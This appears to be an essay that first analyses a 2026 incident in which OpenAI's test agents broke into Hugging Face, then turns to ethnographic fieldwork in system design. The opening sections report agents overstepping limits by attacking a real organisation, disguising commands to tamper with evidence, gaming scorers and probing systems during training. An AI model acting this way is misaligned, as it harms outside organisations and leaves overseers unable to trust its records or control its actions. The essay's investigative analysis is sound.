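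Better organisation might have prevented the breach, but organisational failings do not explain why the agents acted as they did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting anything, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions as the motive. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the flag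 was obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The lack of malice is only partly reassuring. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but still treated finding a solution as its goal. At least one refused to join an attack it called malicious, according to the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The agents could therefore recognise that the attack might be wrong, but this did not reliably stop them.

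Agents also tampered with evidence by disguising some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts that METR assessed. OpenAI found little sign that its models had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic scorers. Even so, a safety team that relies on an agent's record of its own actions has to consider whether the agent might have altered that record, a problem it wouldn't have with a valve.

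### How the organisation shaped the model

The agents had learned some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI later found that, during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack, the model had tried to probe the surrounding system more often as training went on.

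Some training exercises had missing files or broken tools, and an agent could complete them only by doing something its developers had not intended. OpenAI tries to repair such exercises but says it cannot catch every fault at the scale of its training. A weakness in how the organisation checked exercises therefore produced a disposition in the model. Repairing the exercises would help the next model but would not by itself change the one already trained. This is a good reason to test a model directly, even if its faults came from the organisation that built it.

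Faulty tasks mattered again during the July tests. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Removing impossible tasks from the test could have reduced the danger without changing the model. But in ordinary use people will also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, so a developer still needs to know how its agents respond to them.

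The size of the test mattered too. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single message was enough to start the main message board. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would leave such a message, and that the agents act independently. The chance that at least one of *n* agents does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of behaving unsafely, the chance that at least one does is about 1% for 100 agents and 95% for 30,000. A researcher who tested 100 agents would probably conclude that the behaviour does not happen. The tendency is a property of the model, but the organisation decides how many agents to run and whether a message from one can reach the rest.

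### Changing the setting and changing the model

A comparison from the incident helps to separate the effect of the model from that of its setting. After the breach, OpenAI repeated the security test with the same models, changing only the software and instructions around them to those it provides with Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level in some cases.

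This result strongly supports the view that safety depends on more than the model. It also means that a laboratory cannot measure a model's dispositions once and treat them as fixed. But OpenAI was testing its own remedy after the event, and the result does not show how the models would behave under instructions nobody has tried. A developer also has to run some tests without the usual safeguards to find out what a model can do.

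The other comparison favours the model-centred side. Two models, which OpenAI says were comparable in scale, took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells in a version with more safeguards. The other was an internal research model trained to be especially persistent and to work well with other agents, and it was responsible for most of the break-in. The same organisation therefore got different behaviour from different models. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the result also depends on how many agents used each model and which tasks they had.

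Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three models from Anthropic, another AI developer, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April. Misconfiguration suggests an organisational cause, but how much blame belongs to the configuration depends on what the models had reason to think they were attacking. If nothing distinguished the real organisations from the practice targets, correcting the configuration should remove most of the danger. But if the models recognised that the targets were real and continued, as some of OpenAI's agents did, they could do the same in another setting. The involvement of three models does not show which explanation is right, because they came from one developer and could have shared both its testing mistakes and its training methods.

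### What the investigators could examine

Outsiders know more about the behaviour of OpenAI's agents than about the company's decisions. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They had to use AI agents for much of the analysis because there was so much material, and these agents often made mistakes. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

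OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on those from 7 July onwards. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that, in some decisions about the report, it took into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future.

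The organisation-centred view is harder to judge because independent researchers checked what the agents wrote and did, but the account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a broader inquiry that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

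After the death of Elaine Herzberg, the NTSB could examine Uber's decisions as well as the car's software. A commenter on METR's report wanted investigators of AI incidents to have similar access and independence. At OpenAI, such investigators could have asked who had the authority to stop the test on 27 June, what they knew about the messages colleagues had seen in May, and what they thought OpenAI would lose by pausing it.

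## Can close studies of work guide design in time?

Investigators usually reach a company after something has gone wrong. Fieldworkers offer to study the work earlier, while the company can still change its plans. Engineers doubt that these studies can be finished in time, or that the findings will tell them what to build.

Suppose she spends three months with the software company's reviewers and two more writing her report. After four months the company switches the agent to a new model, so her report describes how reviewers dealt with an agent the company no longer uses. She watched six people in one office, but the company has eighty people in three offices. The manager who paid for the report finds sixty pages of careful description and no recommendation. Much of the description covers how reviewers question whoever wrote a change, a job the company has just decided to give to another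 AI system.

Fieldworkers have raised much of this complaint themselves. *The Uses of Ethnography*, an unsigned text about the Lancaster air traffic control project and its successors, was posted online in 2008 but seems to date from the mid-1990s. It admits that social research in the field can last for years and that software engineers would regard this as a joke. It calls the case for using such research in design "a promissory note". Most of the successful studies took place in control rooms, where a few people work together and a single observer can see nearly everything.

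### Shorter fieldwork

The Lancaster researchers responded by looking for quicker ways to work. Hughes, King and colleagues (1994) compared their experience of fieldwork across several projects, and *The Uses of Ethnography* describes four forms that fieldwork can take. The last column of the table applies these forms to the software company.

| Form | What the fieldworker does | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
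| Concurrent | Alternates visits with the designers' work on a prototype | Watch reviewers between versions of the screen that shows the agent's changes |
| "Quick and dirty" | Visits briefly to get a general sense of a large workplace | Spend two weeks across the three offices before anyone decides what the agent will do |
| Evaluative | Checks design decisions that engineers have already made | Watch one team use the new reviewing procedure before the others adopt it |
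| Re-examination | Looks for ideas in earlier studies | Read existing studies of code review before the first design meeting |

In the air traffic control project, a fieldworker spent about four weeks in the control room and then answered the designers' questions at length. Meanwhile, the designers built a first prototype. The fieldworker went back to investigate their questions, and the team repeated this cycle about four times, until more fieldwork added little. Working controllers then tried the nearly finished version and could judge fine details that a fieldworker would have needed years of experience to notice.

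So fieldwork can keep pace with design, at least in a small research team. The project doesn't show that fieldwork made air traffic control safer, because nobody used the prototype to control real aircraft.

In a later project, the team wanted to build a tool that software engineers could use to record the reasons for their design decisions. The fieldwork was harder than before because one of the projects they were observing was cancelled and a manager was reluctant to let a stranger watch a team under pressure. At another site, about a hundred engineers were working on aircraft electronics, far too many for one person to follow. The fieldworker still learned enough to show that the tool was a mistake as first conceived, because it would work only if everybody used it consistently and the engineers already had more tools than they wanted.

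They may also have had a sound economic reason to avoid it, which Anderson's *Representations and Requirements* (1994) takes from the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin. Suppose that recording decisions takes 20 days and saves 60 days of maintenance later if the company doesn't cancel the project first. Recording is worthwhile only if the project's chance of survival is above 20 ÷ 60, or one in three. If just a quarter of projects survive, the expected saving is 15 days, which is less than the 20 days spent recording. The extra work could also delay the project and make cancellation more likely.

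However, a short visit will probably miss rare events. If the billing program has a serious emergency about once every six months, and emergencies happen independently, a four-week visit has a 14% chance of including one. The fieldworker would have to ask about past emergencies or look at records, and engineers could do both without her.

### From one workplace to others

Designers don't always need a new study. *From Workplace to Development*, a review of many workplace studies, argues that designers can learn from these studies taken together. Dourish and Button (1998) give an example of this in *On "Technomethodology"*. Button had helped to study British printers who entered their work into workflow software after doing it. The Freeflow project used that study to design a different kind of workflow software, which separated the logical dependencies between tasks from the order in which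 people carry them out.

The designers of Freeflow could start without spending months on fieldwork because others had already done it. But Dourish and Button warn that designers who rely on a written account may lose touch with the people who will use the system. Dourish and Button don't report whether any printers worked better with Freeflow.

Anyone who reuses a study assumes that its findings hold elsewhere. Dourish and Button cite conversation analysts' model of turn-taking, which applies to people of different occupations, sexes and nationalities even though each conversation unfolds differently. Researchers can check such a claim by recording more conversations.

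It is harder to say what would count as repeating Lucy Suchman's photocopier study. A researcher could find a similar machine and set the same tasks, but people who grew up with touchscreens would be a different kind of beginner. A better test would use a new machine and look for the same misunderstanding, in which a user takes the next instruction as confirmation that the last step was right.

Stuart Reeves, a University of Nottingham researcher who studies how people use computers, gives a reason for caution in *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He felt that much of what he and his colleagues had to say about voice assistants repeated arguments that Suchman and others had already made. This could mean that her findings apply to very different machines, or that researchers trained on her book notice what they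 learned from it to look for. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could write down beforehand where they expect users to go wrong, then give the recordings to an analyst who has not seen the predictions.

### Building a concept into a computer

Dourish, a computer scientist, and Button, an ethnomethodologist, also wanted designers to use ethnomethodology's ideas directly. They observed that in the Lancaster projects, sociologists brought back requirements and computer scientists built systems much as before. Dourish and Button proposed "technomethodology", which uses ethnomethodology to rethink basic concepts of computing.

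They started with abstraction, the practice of hiding how a program works behind something simpler, such as a picture of a folder. In their example, a user copies many files by dragging them onto a folder, and the progress bar stops at 40%. The folder is really on another computer, and the connection has failed. The user cannot tell whether her computer has read 40% of the files from its own disk or whether 40% of them have reached the other computer.

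Different icons for local and remote folders would not help enough. What happens also depends on the network, the types of file and what other people are doing at the time, and designers cannot draw an icon for every combination. People avoid this problem with each other because their actions are accountable in Garfinkel's sense, which means that others can see what they are doing as they do it.

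Dourish and Button therefore want the computer to display a simplified model of the process while it copies data. The model shows data passing through a chain of "buckets", which might stand for temporary storage or the network connection. It also shows the rules for moving data from one bucket to the next. Because the progress bar is attached to a particular point in the chain, the user can see what the 40% refers to.

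The program's behaviour has to drive this display, which Dourish and Button call an "account". Otherwise it would show only what the designer expected to happen. Unlike an error message, the account is available when nothing has failed, so the user could also consult it to judge whether the copying will finish before her lift home arrives.

This answers the complaint that ethnomethodology ends in description, because it led to a specific design. But Dourish and Button don't test the design on users, who might find the buckets as puzzling as the bar. They acknowledge that designers already wanted to make computers understandable, and add that an explanation has to come from what the computer is doing on that occasion.

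That idea is useful for the coding agent, which can write a fluent summary of its own work. The summary is also model output and may not match what the agent did. A log, kept by ordinary software, of every file the agent opened and every test it ran would be closer to an account. The reviewer could use it to check whether "all tests passed" refers to the company's full set or to three tests that the agent chose.

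### What a study should give designers

Many researchers have tried to satisfy designers with a list of recommendations. Plowman, Rogers and Ramage examined workplace studies in 1995 and observed, as Dourish and Button report, that researchers on computer-supported cooperative work almost had to end a field study with "Implications for Design" to get it published. Researchers included this section even when nobody was designing a system. A list written to get a study published is weak evidence that the fieldwork could help an engineer.

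Anderson thought that designers had misunderstood ethnography by treating it as a way to collect facts about users, which anyone with reasonable social skills, time and patience can do. He thought ethnographers contribute an analysis that leads designers to question how they have defined the problem. He described this as opening up "the play of possibilities".

One example comes from Richard Harper, who observed a group of designers. They used e-mail constantly but insisted on getting important agreements signed on paper. People kept moving between teams, and a new manager might not feel bound by a predecessor's promise. A signed sheet was hard to deny, whereas anyone could claim that an e-mail had got lost. An engineer who didn't know this might see the paper as duplication and remove it. A secure electronic signature could now do the same job, provided that the system's designer knows what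 the paper was for.

Dourish (2006), in *Implications for Design*, likewise argued that a list of implications may be the wrong measure of an ethnography. The company paying for the study can fairly ask what the right measure is, and one possibility is whether the study changed a decision. By that standard the Lancaster study of software engineers succeeded, because it gave the team good reason to rethink its tool, even though the fieldworker struggled to connect the findings to clear design objectives.

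Simonsen and Kensing (1997) say that fieldworkers who want to influence design may need to accept unfamiliar working conditions, as designers have done. They quote Hughes and co-authors, who admit that sociology "may not in fact stand up very well" when designers build its analyses into real systems.

### Do the two fields mean the same things?

Reeves asks whether ethnomethodologists and AI researchers can exchange ideas, or whether their approaches are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common terms in which to compare their claims. When AI researchers say that a program "learns" or "recognises" something, they may mean a technical procedure. People then take the word in its everyday sense and credit the program with doing what a person does. Some ethnomethodologists regard this as a confusion about what the words mean, which a better program would not remove.

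Reeves also draws on the history of research in human-computer interaction. Textbooks turned Suchman's argument into "situated action theory", and many researchers mistook ethnomethodology for a kind of ethnography. Technologists had more money, so their interests could easily determine what everyone studied. He thinks some ethnomethodologists became too attached to helping designers.

Ethnomethodologists could instead try to win AI researchers over to their approach, criticise AI's concepts, or learn the technical work and study how people do it. Reeves and his colleagues did something like the last of these when they studied "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person plays the part of an AI system, in this case a voice-controlled robot vacuum cleaner. Such a study matters to engineers because a result that depends on the hidden person's skill may not carry over to a machine.

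Reeves mostly raises questions without answering them, and his worry applies more to shared theories than to practical work. An engineer and an ethnomethodologist can agree that reviewers approved four of twenty planted faults, and can study the recordings together to find out how, even if they never agree on whether the coding agent "understands" a fault report.

### Who benefits from the description

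Some sociologists object that ethnomethodologists ignore institutions and the importance of power. Lewis Coser made this accusation in his 1975 presidential address to the American Sociological Association. On this view, a close description of code review leaves out who owns the company, who can dismiss the reviewers, and who keeps the money that the agent saves. Anderson mentions a related objection from the left, that ethnographers have usually had more power and status than the people they study, and have often worked for those in charge.

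The problem is worse when fieldworkers work for designers. *The Uses of Ethnography* points out that fieldworkers try not to disrupt people's work, although employers often buy computers to reorganise that work and reduce the number of people doing it. A reviewer who spends a month showing a fieldworker how she spots a bad change may be helping her employer to replace her.

In 1997, Emanuel Schegloff, a founder of conversation analysis, gave an influential reply to this kind of criticism. He argued that researchers should show that power matters to the people in a recording before using it to explain what they do. If a junior reviewer says "I'm sure you've already thought of this" before pointing out a senior colleague's mistake, others can examine his caution in the recording. Researchers who begin with a theory of domination could find domination in any conversation.

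This is a good rule for analysing a conversation, but it cannot resolve the whole objection. A plan to cut the reviewers' jobs will affect them even if they know nothing about it and so show no sign of it in their talk. To learn about the plan, a researcher has to look at budgets and contracts or question managers, as an organisational researcher would.

### Changing models and hidden use

AI makes fieldwork harder partly because the models change quickly. Alcaras and Ricci, who studied students using chatbots in Paris, finished with their first group in spring 2025, and their paper is dated that December. Some of the chatbots' mistakes may have disappeared by then.

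Findings about people may stay true longer than findings about a model. For example, whether a junior reviewer dares to reject a senior colleague's change probably does not depend on the version of the agent. A fieldworker could mark which of her findings depend on the current model and return for a few days to check those when the company replaces the model.

A fieldworker may also have trouble seeing the AI in use. Alcaras and Ricci say that many workers use chatbots without their managers' knowledge, and hide or play down their use because colleagues might think them lazy or incompetent. Such a worker may stop using the chatbot when a fieldworker sits beside him. Researchers also cannot observe what happens on the chatbot company's side, and many online services have restricted researchers' access to data.

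Alcaras and Ricci tried to get round this by meeting participants in groups outside their workplaces. Participants donated their conversations, annotated them, compared several models' answers to the same prompt, and commented on drafts of the findings. The plan covers 32 people in four groups, including artists and civil servants. The researchers have published their full procedure so others can try it elsewhere.

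Donated logs show exactly what people typed and what the chatbot answered, but not whether they read the whole answer, what they asked a colleague instead, or which conversations they decided not to donate. Group sessions can fill some of these gaps, but only with what participants remember and are willing to tell each other. Talking about their habits every few weeks may also change those habits. Neither method includes observing the colleague who later receives the work.

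The software company could collect its agent's logs automatically, so that people couldn't leave out the embarrassing parts. But reviewers who knew their manager could read everything might start writing for the manager, or move their real questions to a private account.

### Inside an AI developer

AI developers are harder to study than the companies that use their products. They have trade secrets to protect, and their managers have the same reasons to keep strangers away from a busy team as the manager who was reluctant to admit the Lancaster researchers. One remedy is to place independent evaluators inside the developer, with access to its staff and systems.

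The investigators from METR and Redwood Research came to OpenAI only after the breach and soon left. Evaluators who stayed for months could watch how staff respond to an alarm when a deadline is close.

Evaluators would need access to more than the models. An evaluator who spends all day running tests will learn about a decision to continue training only from the people who made it. Staff may speak more carefully when an evaluator is in the room, and an evaluator who needs the developer's permission to stay has a reason to avoid conflict. Even with full access to the developer, she would not see the programmer at the software company who has ten minutes to review the agent's next change.
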